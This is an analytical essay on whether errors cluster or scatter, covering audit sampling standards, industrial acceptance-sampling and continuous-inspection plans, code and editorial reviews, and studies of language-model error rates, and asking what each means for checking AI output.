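A newer study, *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling (2014)*, examined 160 uses of audit sampling at one large firm after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that tightened the rules on company controls and created the PCAOB. Errors were significantly rarer and smaller than in earlier research, and samples were significantly larger. The drop in errors is what one would expect if better controls prevent them, but much else in accounting changed between the two periods. The comparison also can't settle whether, in any one year, companies with weaker controls had more errors. Auditors assume this when they take smaller samples at companies with strong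 controls.

Audit firms also differ in their sampling policies. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed the national offices of the Big 4 accounting firms and two other international firms, and found that their methods and inputs differed enough to produce different sample sizes. Two firms could therefore record different numbers of errors in the same ledger, even if both applied the standards properly.

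### Errors that auditors set aside

When an auditor finds an error, she has to consider its nature and cause. Under ISA 530, if she notices that many of the errors share a feature, such as a location, product line or period, she may also check every item with that feature. This makes good use of clustering. If a clerk in one warehouse misread the price list in March, the auditor should check that warehouse's March invoices.

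Her investigation may also suggest that the error was a one-off. The FRC's edition of ISA 530 defines an *anomaly* as an error that is "demonstrably not representative of misstatements or deviations in a population", and allows the auditor to leave it out of her projection. The standard reserves this for "extremely rare circumstances" and requires a high degree of certainty, which she must get through additional work showing that the error does not affect the remaining items. She must still count the error itself if the company doesn't correct it. *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), from the Irish audit regulator IAASA, has the same definition, and the AUASB's Australian edition has the same conditions. AS 2315 has no exemption for anomalies.

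Auditors nevertheless often isolate errors, which means they don't project them to the whole population. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo (1986), in *Sample error characteristics and projection of error to audit populations*, addressed how an error's features affect whether auditors project it. A later paper, *Projecting sample misstatements to audit populations*, describes a conflict between theory and practice in the earlier research. Auditors commonly isolate errors they believe are confined to a well-defined part of the population, although in theory they should isolate few. The paper also presents evidence that auditors rely on "containment information", which is information that an error is confined in this way.

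An error may be isolated because the entries around it are correct, or because nothing like it will occur elsewhere. Only the second kind of isolation justifies leaving the error out of a projection. Scattered errors are isolated in the first sense, and together they make up the whole error rate.

Suppose an auditor randomly samples 50 entries from a ledger of 1,000, in which 20 are overstated by $3,000 each, or $60,000 in total. On average, her sample contains one of the 20. If she projects the errors she finds to the whole ledger, her estimates average $60,000, but if she treats each error as a one-off and counts only its $3,000, they average $3,000, a twentieth of the true amount. Counting errors this way, with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, she would have to find 17 wrong entries in her sample before she objected.

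*Projecting sample misstatements to audit populations* shows, however, that an estimate which excludes errors known not to recur can be more precise than an unbiased one, depending on the sample size and how frequent the errors are. In an extreme case where only one of the 1,000 entries is wrong, by $3,000, nineteen samples in twenty will miss the error and give an estimate of zero, and the twentieth will give $60,000. These estimates average $3,000, but none of them is close to it. An auditor who finds the error and somehow knows that it is the only one will get a much better estimate by recording $3,000 than by projecting the error to the other entries.

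With a sample this small, projecting errors is no more precise than setting them aside, even in the ledger with 20 errors. The projected figure is zero, $60,000 or $120,000 depending on whether the auditor finds none, one or two of the errors, and it is typically off by about $58,000 (root mean square). The figure from an auditor who sets every error aside is typically off by about $57,000, but it is almost always far too low, whereas projections are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This matters because auditors have to add up the projected errors from all their samples before judging the financial statements as a whole. Over 20 such accounts, the errors total $1.2 million. The projected total is typically off by about $260,000, because the misses partly cancel. The total from the auditor who sets errors aside averages $60,000, which is $1.14 million too low.

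An auditor who finds a clerk's mistake can ask him about it and may learn that he was standing in for a colleague that week. She then knows which entries are in doubt and can check them all. She would lack this information if AI errors were scattered. If a model misreads one invoice date in 300 for no visible reason, the only available explanation is that it sometimes misreads dates, which applies equally to every invoice she has not checked. Although each misreading will look like a one-off, because nothing connects it to any other, she could not show with a high degree of certainty that the rest are unaffected without checking most of them.

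### Why auditors test software so little

For automated controls, auditors follow almost the opposite rule and accept very few tests. If a program designed to block invoices that don't match the purchase order amount blocks one such invoice, it will block the next one of the same kind, because it applies the same instructions to both. In the terms of the previous section, the intraclass correlation is 1 within each kind of case, so a second test of the same kind adds no information.

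The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, if the company also controls its computer systems well. It also allows auditors to carry a result over from one year to the next, which it calls *benchmarking*. The auditor tests the program once to establish a baseline. In later years she may conclude that it still works without repeating the test, if she verifies that nobody has changed it and if the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective. She has to renew the baseline after a time. She should also consider the data the program uses, since a correct interest calculation gives wrong results if the table of rates is corrupted.

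This is the strongest clustering assumption in the standards, and it is reasonable for conventional software because a bug affects every case that triggers it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, a company designs a control assuming that a file will contain only positive amounts, and the control stops being effective once negative amounts appear. An auditor who thinks of testing the control with a negative amount needs to do so only once.

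The PCAOB allows benchmarking because entirely automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". A language model also fits that description, but it may still treat like cases differently. Suppose a company uses one to match invoices with purchase orders, and it makes the wrong decision on one invoice in 300, with no pattern. A single test has a 99.7% chance of finding no error. Sixty tests, the number in the PCAOB's example for controls, would find no errors 82% of the time. The auditor would need about 900 tests to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. If the company handles 90,000 invoices a year, the model will make about 300 wrong decisions.

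Companies can set some models to always give the same answer to identical inputs. An auditor could then repeat her test and get the same result. But two invoices of the same kind still differ in wording and layout, so the model may read one correctly and misread the other.

Benchmarking also requires that the program has not changed. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that is unlikely to change, for instance because the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. A company that uses a model over the internet can't modify it either, but the vendor can replace it. COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for internal control, named model drift and frequent configuration changes among the risks of generative AI. If the company can keep the same version of the model, the auditor can carry over an error rate to the next year, provided that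 she measured it on a large random sample and has reason to believe that next year's invoices will resemble this year's.

### What regulators have said about AI tools

Britain's FRC published guidance on generative AI in March 2026 and said in its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), that no other audit regulator had done so. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers tools that audit firms use themselves rather than AI in their clients' controls, but the testing problem is much the same. The guidance describes LLM behaviour as "inherently probabilistic and not fully predictable". It suggests that firms test a tool on its expected uses, edge cases, known weaknesses and diverse cases, because it is hard to predict where such tools will do badly.

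Testing edge cases and known weaknesses is useful if errors cluster there. But a test set made up largely of difficult cases can't estimate how often the tool will fail in ordinary use, because it isn't a random sample of that use. If errors are scattered, the firm would need to test many ordinary cases. The guidance doesn't specify how many, and it leaves the tolerance for errors to professional judgement.

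The FRC also says that human review may be less extensive if a tool consistently does well in testing. This resembles the rule about sound controls, but an estimated error rate can be enough to justify it. If a firm has measured a low error rate on enough representative cases, and can accept that rate, it may reasonably check less. But it can't treat a short run of good results as if they came from a test of conventional software.

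In one of the FRC's two worked examples, the auditor relies little on the tool. An LLM summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, but she still has to read the minutes herself. This protects her against omissions, which no sample of the summary's statements could reveal. AS 2315 likewise warns that sampling the items recorded in a ledger can't reveal items that nobody recorded. The auditor then reviews in more detail the parts of the summary that conflict with what she already knew about the company or affect her view of the risks, so a wrong statement that agrees with her expectations may get less attention.

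The other example relies on the tool more. An LLM reads all of a client's sales contracts and looks for signs of risk, such as refund terms. A separate component uses these signs to score each contract, and auditors test those above a threshold. Nobody routinely checks the classification of each contract, and the FRC's hypothetical firm treats the tool's performance in testing as "a good proxy" for its performance in use. While testing the high-scoring contracts, auditors are supposed to watch for signs of trouble among the others. That would work for a systematic fault, such as a type of clause that the tool keeps misjudging. But if the model overlooks a refund clause in a single contract, that contract may score too low to be tested, and nothing in the contracts that auditors read will point to the error. Auditors could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of the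 low-scoring contracts.

The FRC recognises that a tool which covers every item may give less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional testing does. Auditors already distinguish *sampling risk*, which comes from examining only part of the population, from *nonsampling risk*, which includes missing an error in an item that was examined. An LLM that reads all the contracts removes sampling risk but may add to nonsampling risk. According to the PCAOB, firms can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level through adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct of their practice. A firm using a tool that misses one clause in 300 would have to measure that risk before calling it negligible.

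Other bodies have been less specific. In August 2026, the IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, proposed revisions to ISA 330 and to the standards on audit evidence and analytical procedures, partly in response to new technology. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final versions. In the United States, CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit* notes that the PCAOB's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not cover AI specifically. It adds that, according to PCAOB staff, firms still use generative AI mostly for administration and research, such as drafting memos. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission expected to issue reminders and questions for companies to consider rather than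 detailed rules.

Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* has the most practical advice for companies that already use generative AI in their controls. It recommends that management agree early with its auditors on what will count as sufficient evidence that such a control works. Until a standard-setter sets a number of tests, each company and its auditor will have to decide whether one, 60 or 900 is enough.

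## Which rules for inspecting goods, code and text assume that errors cluster?

Auditors decide how much to check largely based on a company's controls. Factory inspectors, programmers and editors rely more on what they have already found. They check more after bad results and can check less after good ones. These rules help if errors cluster. Inspectors expect errors to cluster in a stretch of production, programmers in a *module* (a separately written part of a program), and editors in an article or in one author's work.

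### Switching rules for goods

Many inspectors of goods follow rules that grew out of the US military's need to test munitions in the Second World War without testing every one. The last military edition was MIL-STD-105E, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The international standard that descends from it is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), now in its third edition.

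Both start from an *acceptable quality level* (AQL), the highest average defect rate the buyer finds satisfactory. Tables then give the sample size. In an example from the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, lots contain 151 to 280 items and the AQL is 1%. The inspector checks 50 items from each lot and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. This is *normal* inspection, and what she does next depends on her record of inspection results. The military rules are as follows.

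| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive lots |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive lots accepted |
| Normal to reduced (optional) | Ten consecutive lots accepted, few enough defects in their samples, and steady production |
| Reduced to normal | A lot rejected, or production irregular or delayed |
| Tightened to no acceptance by sampling | Five lots rejected in total during tightened inspection |

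In the example, tightened inspection means checking 80 items instead of 50 and still allowing only one defective item. After the fifth rejection, sampling can't resume until the supplier has corrected the fault.

NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is meant to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. ISO says the decision rests implicitly on an estimate of the defect rate in the production process. The switching rules fit ISO's description better, because they use past lots to set the sample size for lots that nobody has inspected yet. This works only if the process stays much the same from one lot to the next. It doesn't require defects to cluster within a lot, or even lots to differ from one another.

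Suppose a supplier's defects are scattered and their rate never changes. A formula in *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the share of lots that would get tightened inspection, leaving aside reduced inspection and the stopping rule. The share is 99% at a constant 3% defect rate, and 17% at 1%, the level the buyer has agreed to, where every switch to tightened inspection is due to chance. So an inspector can use the rules to tell a bad supplier from a good one even if defects are scattered, but not to tell one supplier's good lots from his bad ones, because his lots differ only by chance. At a constant 1%, she would reject about 11% of his lots, and by Mood's theorem the items she didn't check in those lots would be no worse than the rest.

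Brown and Rutemiller report in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling* that critics, especially in Japan, found an earlier edition of the rules too severe on goods of acceptable quality. Assuming a constant defect rate, Brown and Rutemiller calculate that for an AQL of 0.4%, the full set of rules would reject 2% to 17% of lots from a process with exactly that defect rate, depending on the lot size.

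The rules protect the buyer more when quality changes over time. If a worn machine raises the defect rate from 1% to 10%, the inspector rejects 97% of lots under normal inspection and usually switches to tightened inspection after two lots.

The 2026 edition adds a further reward for good quality, *skip-lot* inspection, in which the inspector picks some lots at random and doesn't check them. If defects are scattered at a low, steady rate, the buyer loses only the chance to remove the few defects that the skipped samples would have contained. But if the process can go wrong suddenly, a bad lot may pass because it was skipped. ISO therefore has rules for qualifying a producer for skip-lot inspection and for disqualifying him.

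Both standards also limit which results an inspector can use as evidence. ISO intends its rules for a series of lots from one producer using one process, and an inspector with two suppliers has to keep two records. The Department of Defense applies the switching rules separately to each class of defect, so repeated rejections for scratches don't lead to stricter checks for dangerous faults. Editors, by contrast, often treat clumsy prose as a sign of wrong facts.

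### Dodge's plan for continuous production

Switching rules apply to goods grouped into lots, but goods on a conveyor belt may not be grouped that way. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for this case, which *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes. The inspector checks every unit until *i* units in a row are good, then checks only a fraction *f* of the units, picked without bias. When she finds a defective unit, she goes back to checking every unit. She replaces each defective unit she finds with a good one.

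Take i = 50 and f = 0.1, and suppose each unit has a 1% chance of being defective, independently of the others. With p for this chance and q = 1 − p, the average lengths of the two phases are

full checking: (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i) = 0.395 / (0.01 × 0.605) ≈ 65 units

sampling: 1 / (f × p) = 1 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 units

In an average cycle of 1,065 units, she checks all 65 units in the first phase and 100 of the 1,000 in the second. That comes to 165 units, or 15.5% of production. The general formula for the share she checks is

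F = f / (f + (1 − f) × q^i)

Because she replaces the defects she finds, the rate that remains is 1% × (1 − 0.155), or 0.845%.

If she had instead checked a random 15.5% of all units, she would also have left 0.845% of units defective. Under the plan, she went back to checking every unit after each defect she found, but the units she then checked were no more likely to be defective than any others.

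Now suppose the same number of defects all come in one bad stretch. Of 20,000 units, 19,000 are good, and the other 1,000 come in a row, with one in five defective. When the stretch begins, she is checking one unit in ten, so on average nine defective units get past her before she catches one. She then checks every unit until the stretch is over and she has seen 50 good units in a row.

| For 20,000 units with 200 defects | Constant 1% rate | One bad spell |
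|---|---|---|
| Share of units she checks under Dodge's plan | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| Defects left by the plan | 169 | 9 |
| Defects left by checking the same share at random | 169 | 171 |

With slightly less work, the plan now removes more than 95% of the defects, against about 15% when they were scattered.

Dodge's plan still has an advantage when defects are scattered, because the inspector doesn't have to know their rate. If the rate were a constant 10%, she would check 96% of the units under the plan and leave 0.44% defective, while a random check of 15.5% would leave 8.45%. With these settings, the average defect rate after inspection can't exceed about 2.2%, whatever the original rate, as long as it is constant. But she could also estimate the rate from a random sample and then decide what share to check. Once she knows the rate, the plan is no better than random checking unless the rate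 changes.

Dodge's proof of this guarantee assumes that defects are scattered. It requires the process to be in *statistical control*, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines as a constant chance of a defect, with every item independent of the others. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) shows that a limit still exists without that assumption, but it can be much higher. In the worst case, the process makes only good units while the inspector checks everything and only bad ones while she samples. In our example, about ten bad units would follow every 50 good ones, and nine of the ten would get through, so 9 in 60 units, or 15% of the output, would be defective.

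No factory behaves like that, but some produce defects in short runs, which also make the plan less effective. Sampath Kumar (1983), in *Note on MIL-STD-1235 (ORD) Continuous Sampling Procedures for Markov-Dependent Processes*, cites a study of continuous production of glass bottles from a mould, in which good and defective bottles came in runs. He modelled a plan in which the inspector checks every unit until 43 in a row are good, then checks one in seven. With independent defects, the highest average defect rate that could remain after inspection was 2.09%. With a correlation of 0.74 between each unit and the next, it was 2.65%. At an overall defect rate of 4%, that correlation makes the average run of defects only about four units long, so a run is often over before the inspector checks one of its units, and full checking resumes too late to catch it. Clustering helps only if the runs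 last longer than the inspector takes to detect them. For any fixed overall defect rate, the rate that remains after inspection falls towards zero as the correlation approaches 1 and the runs become very long.

In 1951, Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, published two later versions of the plan that test whether a defect is isolated. In one, described by Hryniewicz, an inspector who finds a defective unit keeps sampling and returns to full checking only if another turns up soon afterwards. This reacts slowly when quality suddenly gets worse, so the other version also has the inspector check the next four units immediately. The chance that at least one of those four is defective is 4% if defects are scattered at 1%, but 59% in a stretch where one unit in five is defective. An editor who finds a wrong claim can likewise check the next four claims before deciding whether to read the whole chapter.

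Clerical work has had similar plans since the 1940s. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes one that the US Census Bureau used for coding answers and punching them onto cards. An inspector could divide the cards into packs of ten and check one random card from each pack until she had found three errors. If that took at least 100 packs, she started again. If it took only 40, she checked every card in the next 60 packs. With these numbers, the average error rate after inspection can't exceed 2.7% in the long run, however the errors are arranged. This makes the plan safer than Dodge's for a process that nobody understands. But if errors are scattered, the 60 packs she checks in full are no worse than any other 60. Girshick also warned that an average can hide "spotty" work, with long stretches of good output and some very bad ones, so the guarantee is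 little help to a user who gets a bad stretch.

### Rules for code

Software teams apply the same reasoning to parts of a program. Glenford Myers wrote in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) that the chance of more errors in a section of a program is proportional to the number already found there. If testers have found five errors in module A and one in module B, they should expect more of the remaining errors in A. Myers added the condition that nobody had deliberately tested A harder. This condition matters because more checking produces more recorded errors, as it does in auditors' working papers.

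Michael Fagan, who developed formal code inspections at IBM, based a rule on a similar idea in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A small team read all of the code, and the programmer corrected the errors they found. If the corrections changed more than 5% of the material, the team had to inspect all of it again. Otherwise, the inspection leader could decide to check only the corrections.

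Fagan's rule uses the errors that reviewers found to predict the ones they missed. Suppose two modules have 500 lines each, every line has a known 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and reviewers notice 60% of wrong lines. They find nine errors in one module and three in the other, but the expected number they missed is about four in each. They therefore have no reason to reinspect the first module before the second, except that programmers sometimes introduce new errors while correcting old ones. That is a good reason to recheck heavily reworked code even if the original errors were scattered.

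Tom Gilb, a consultant who adapted inspections to requirements and design documents, used samples so that reviewers wouldn't have to read all of a bad document. The reviewers check a few pages against a short list of rules, count the serious defects, allow for the ones they probably missed, and multiply the defects per page by the number of pages. If they find six serious defects on three pages of a 60-page document and normally notice about a third, they estimate 18 defects on those pages and 360 in the whole document. It makes sense to return such a document to its author before anyone reads the other 57 pages.

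Estimating a document's defect rate from sampled pages also works for scattered errors, provided the pages are a fair sample. Using that estimate to decide whether to return the document is less safe. Suppose every document averages one serious defect per page, scattered at random, and a team returns any document with more than three serious defects on its three sampled pages. The team will return about 35% of the documents by chance alone.

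Good evidence shows that faults in code written by people cluster in a few modules. In *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (2000), Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson studied two releases of an Ericsson telephone switching system and reported that about 20% of the modules contained about 60% of the faults that testers found before release. The faults that appeared in operation were even more concentrated, and module size did not explain either result.

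However, the modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards. In the earlier release, 93% of the faults found in testing were in modules that then had no faults in operation, and in the later release 77% were. Someone who had followed Myers's principle and spent the remaining time on the modules with the longest fault lists would mostly have been checking modules that had few or no faults in operation.

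Perhaps the testers had worked harder on some modules and removed most of their faults, while other modules were released with faults that nobody had looked for. That would be consistent with Myers's condition, but Fenton and Ohlsson lacked the data on testing effort to show it. Customers may also have used some modules much more than others, and a fault in code that never runs stays hidden. Either way, the number of faults found is a poor guide to the number left unless one knows how hard people looked.

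Carina Andersson and Per Runeson repeated the study on three other telecommunications projects in *A Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (2007). They confirmed that a few modules held most of the faults, but unlike the original study, they found that modules with many faults before release also tended to have many after it. The concentration of faults is therefore the more reliable finding. Whether faults already found predict the ones that remain seems to depend on the project and on how its testers worked.

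Part of the concentration may also come from counting faults by file. In *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems* (2005), Thomas Ostrand, Elaine Weyuker and Robert Bell used a statistical model to predict where faults would appear in large industrial systems. The 20% of files with the highest predictions contained 83% of the faults on average, but a much simpler model based on file size still found about 73%. Even if every line is equally likely to be wrong, a file of 2,000 lines will have, on average, ten times as many faults as one of 200 lines. In that case, a reviewer who can check only a certain number of lines gains nothing from choosing long files. To know whether sorting the files will help, she needs to check whether faults per line differ between them by more than chance.

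The same test would work for code that a language model writes. If a team records the faults per line in each module and the number of lines checked, it can test whether the modules differ by more than chance. If they don't, reviewers who follow Myers's principle will go back to modules where they found more faults only by chance.

### Editorial spot-checks

The Department of Defense says its sampling plans can cover data, records and administrative procedures, but editors rarely use tables of sample sizes. Wikipedia's review for *Good Article* status is one of the better documented procedures for checking text. An editor can nominate an article, and another editor who has not worked on it reviews it against published criteria. The reviewer has to open the sources for a sample of the citations and check whether they support the text and whether the text copies them too closely.

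Checking a few of an article's citations is sorting, since the reviewer has to decide about that one article. It makes sense if problems with sources are a habit. A writer who cites books from memory, or adds references to sentences already written, will probably do so throughout an article, and a few citations will then reveal it. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly editors' experience, whereas software engineers have counts of faults per module.

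A random check of ten citations will almost always expose an article in which half the citations are bad, but if only three of an article's 100 citations are bad, it will miss all three 73% of the time. Such a check may be good enough for human authors, whose care tends to carry over from one citation to the next.

A language model that gets 3% of the citations wrong in every article would pass most of these checks, and articles would fail only by chance. An editor who pooled the checks to estimate the model's error rate would need a separate record for each model, and probably for each version and type of task, as ISO's inspector keeps one for each producer and process.

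In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows certain signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed the result. The signs include remarks addressed to the user of a chatbot, references to works that don't exist, and citations that make no sense, such as a source older than the event it supposedly describes.

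Under this rule, one invented reference can be enough to delete a whole page. The rule can work even if the model's errors don't cluster, although it seems to assume strongly that they do. An invented book in the reference list shows that the contributor didn't check the list, and probably didn't check the rest of the page either. Any errors the model made elsewhere on the page are then still there, whereas a contributor who had read the sources would have removed many of them. Pages can therefore differ in quality because of who posted them, even if the model makes errors at the same rate on every page.

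Nonexistent references suggest neglect, but real references are much weaker evidence of care. A human editor may have checked the page carefully, or the model may have found real sources and misreported their contents. A contributor can also test all the links automatically and delete the dead ones without reading any of the sources, which removes the evidence of neglect but leaves the wrong claims in place.

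## Are errors scattered or bunched within one piece of AI output?

An editor who finds a wrong date usually reads the sentences around it more closely. Whether this habit makes sense for AI text depends on the type of output. Researchers can check by marking every unit of an output right or wrong and looking at where the wrong ones fall. In short biographies, wrong facts were scattered with little bunching, while in documents that a model edited repeatedly, most of the damage came in a few large bursts.

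### Facts in short biographies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran the most direct test. They asked the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and split each text into single facts. An AI checker compared each fact with Wikipedia and, if it found no support there, with Google results. A supported fact counted as 0 and an unsupported one as 1. The team then calculated the correlation between facts k places apart in the same response:

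r_k = [sum of (x_t − x̄)(x_(t+k) − x̄)] / [sum of (x_t − x̄)²]

Here x_t is the mark for fact t, and x̄ is the average mark in that response, which is the response's error rate.

The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. At an error rate of 9%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the fact after a wrong one has an 18% chance of being wrong, and the fact after a right one about 8%. A reviewer who finds an error therefore has some reason to check the next fact, but hardly any to reread the whole paragraph. Part of the correlation may come from splitting sentences into facts, since one wrong sentence can yield two wrong facts.

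Such a weak link makes an estimate only slightly less precise. If a reviewer checks 25 facts in a row, the design effect is about 1.2, so her estimate of the response's error rate is about as precise as if she had checked 21 facts from separate places. In the earlier example, where a correlation of 0.1 held between all 25 claims on a page, the design effect was 3.4.

Zhao and colleagues also planted errors and found that one false statement at the start did not lead to others. They changed a detail in the first sentence of a biography (in Harrison Ford's case, his date of birth) and had the model continue from there. The share of correct facts in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, as intended. In the second sentence it fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over all the sentences after the first it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

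But errors that a model makes by itself can share a cause that planted errors lack. A model that gets a birth date wrong may have little information about that person, which would make its other claims about him more likely to be wrong too.

The correlation test can't settle the matter either, because it subtracts each response's own average. Suppose half the biographies have an error rate of 2% and the other half 17%, with the errors scattered inside each one. The test would give a correlation of about zero. But measured against the overall rate of 9.5%, the intraclass correlation between facts from the same biography would be about 0.07, nearly as high as in world B, where a clean sample was good evidence about the rest of a document. The test also excludes biographies without errors, because the formula would divide zero by zero for them. So the result means that errors are scattered almost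 randomly within a response, but some responses may still be much worse than others. Counting the error-free biographies would help. If every biography had 60 facts and the same 9% error rate, fewer than 1% would be error-free, so a larger share would show that their error rates differ.

The AI checker's own mistakes add some uncertainty. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of the 786 facts they marked. If its mistakes are random, they pull the measured correlation towards zero, so the true correlation between neighbouring facts is somewhat stronger. But if it mislabels several facts in a row because it lacks the right web page, it adds correlation that isn't in the text.

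The length of the answer made more difference than earlier errors did. When the team asked for 100 words, about 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. If the number of facts grows in line with the number of words, one can work out the error rate of the facts that the longest version adds to the shortest:

(5 × 9.5% − 5.5%) / 4 = 10.5%

The added facts are thus wrong about twice as often as the 5.5% in the short version.

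This could happen because a model loses track as its text grows, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 words on a person's career after a section on his early life. The career section's accuracy barely changed, from 92.5% after 100 words of early life to 92.3% after about 400. But GPT-4o made more errors in 400 words on one topic than in 200 words on each of two topics. For early life and personal life, 82.5% of facts were correct when it wrote about one topic and 85.4% when it wrote about both. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can reliably reproduce and fills the remaining space with doubtful ones. In their example, the 200-word biography of an Indian judge wrongly added that he became a chief justice in 2009.

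Errors therefore do bunch in a sense, among the details that a model adds to reach the requested length. These details don't have to be next to each other, so finding one doesn't tell the reviewer where the others are.

### Documents that a model edits repeatedly

The biographies came from one model, which is now two years old. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o and GPT 5.4 (March 2026), on longer jobs. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, such as ledgers, recipes and film subtitles. In each round, a model makes an edit and then reverses it in a new session, so ten rounds make 20 edits. For example, it splits a non-profit's ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so a program can score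 the result from 0 to 100 by comparing the two.

After 20 steps, the average score was 80.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 71.5 for GPT 5.4. GPT-4o scored 14.7, so findings about one model may not hold for its successors.

Most documents didn't decline smoothly, although the average scores did. Laban and colleagues call a loss of 10 points or more in one round a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's losses, and between 80% and 98% across all the models. Outside them, GPT 5.4 lost only about 6 points per run, or 0.6 points per round. The losses were also concentrated in certain runs. About 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one critical failure, and by the paper's averages, these runs lost about 48 points each to such failures.

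Checking a random sample of entries could work well for finding which of these documents are damaged. If a drop of 20 points meant that one entry in five was wrong, a check of 20 entries would miss the damage only about 1% of the time. This estimate is rough because the score gives some parts of a document more weight than others. One bad edit can spoil many entries. For example, a model that misreads a category while splitting a ledger may put everything in that category in the wrong place. In single rounds with GPT 5.2, splitting and merging edits did worse than edits to individual words or passages, although the correlation with the score was only −0.08.

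It is harder to tell whether the critical failures themselves are scattered over the 20 steps. Statisticians call the chance of a first failure in the next round, for runs that have had none so far, the *hazard rate*. If failures strike at random and all documents are equally vulnerable, the hazard rate stays constant. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of runs by step 2, which is the end of the first round. At that rate in every round, the share of runs with a failure by step 20 would be

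1 − (1 − 0.139)^10 ≈ 78%

The observed share was 55.2%. The table's second column comes from Laban and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from their first figure.

| Editing steps | GPT 5.4 runs with a critical failure so far | If every document had a 13.9% chance per round | If 40% of documents were safe and the rest had a 23.2% chance per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
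| 6 | 30.1% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 52.7% | 43.9% |
| 14 | 48.2% | 64.9% | 50.5% |
| 20 | 55.2% | 77.6% | 55.7% |

One explanation, shown in the last column, is that vulnerable documents fail early. Safe documents then make up a growing share of those that remain, so the hazard rate falls even though no document becomes safer over time. This fits the observed figures to within three points, but the match proves little because the 40% was chosen to produce it. The explanation is plausible because the fields differed greatly. In Python code, for example, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing.

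Repetition is another possible reason. Each document had only 5 to 10 different edits, so many later rounds repeated earlier edits. When Laban and colleagues tested this on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 finished with a score of about 87 after repeating one edit for all ten rounds, compared with 67 when the edits varied. The timing also fits, since the hazard rate among runs without an earlier critical failure averaged about 9% in rounds two to six, when most edits were still new, and about 4% in the last four.

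Chance could also account for part of the gap. If the 13.9% comes from one run for each of the benchmark's 310 sets of documents, the true first-round rate could be as low as 10%. Even a constant 10% would give 65% by step 20, well above what happened. Other models depart from a constant rate by different amounts. A constant first-round rate would have led to critical failures in 77% of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs, compared with the actual 49.7%. For the older GPT 5, the figures are 80% and 71.5%, and its hazard rate rose in the second and third rounds before it fell.

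A check that finds no errors covers only the document as it stood at the time. Of the GPT 5.4 runs without a critical failure by step 10, 22% had one by step 20. A reviewer who approves a document halfway through a job would have to check it again at the end.

### Long tasks

Researchers have asked the same question about AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR measured how often agents complete software tasks of different lengths. A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it, and an agent's *50% horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

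In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. A task consists of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and a longer task has more of them. If every minute of human working time adds the same risk, the chance of success halves with each additional 50% horizon, much as a radioactive material decays. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h, it is

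S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time) should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. METR found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Agents therefore fail on fairly short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict from their results on long ones.

A falling hazard rate would produce this pattern. Statisticians often describe it with a *Weibull curve*,

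S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

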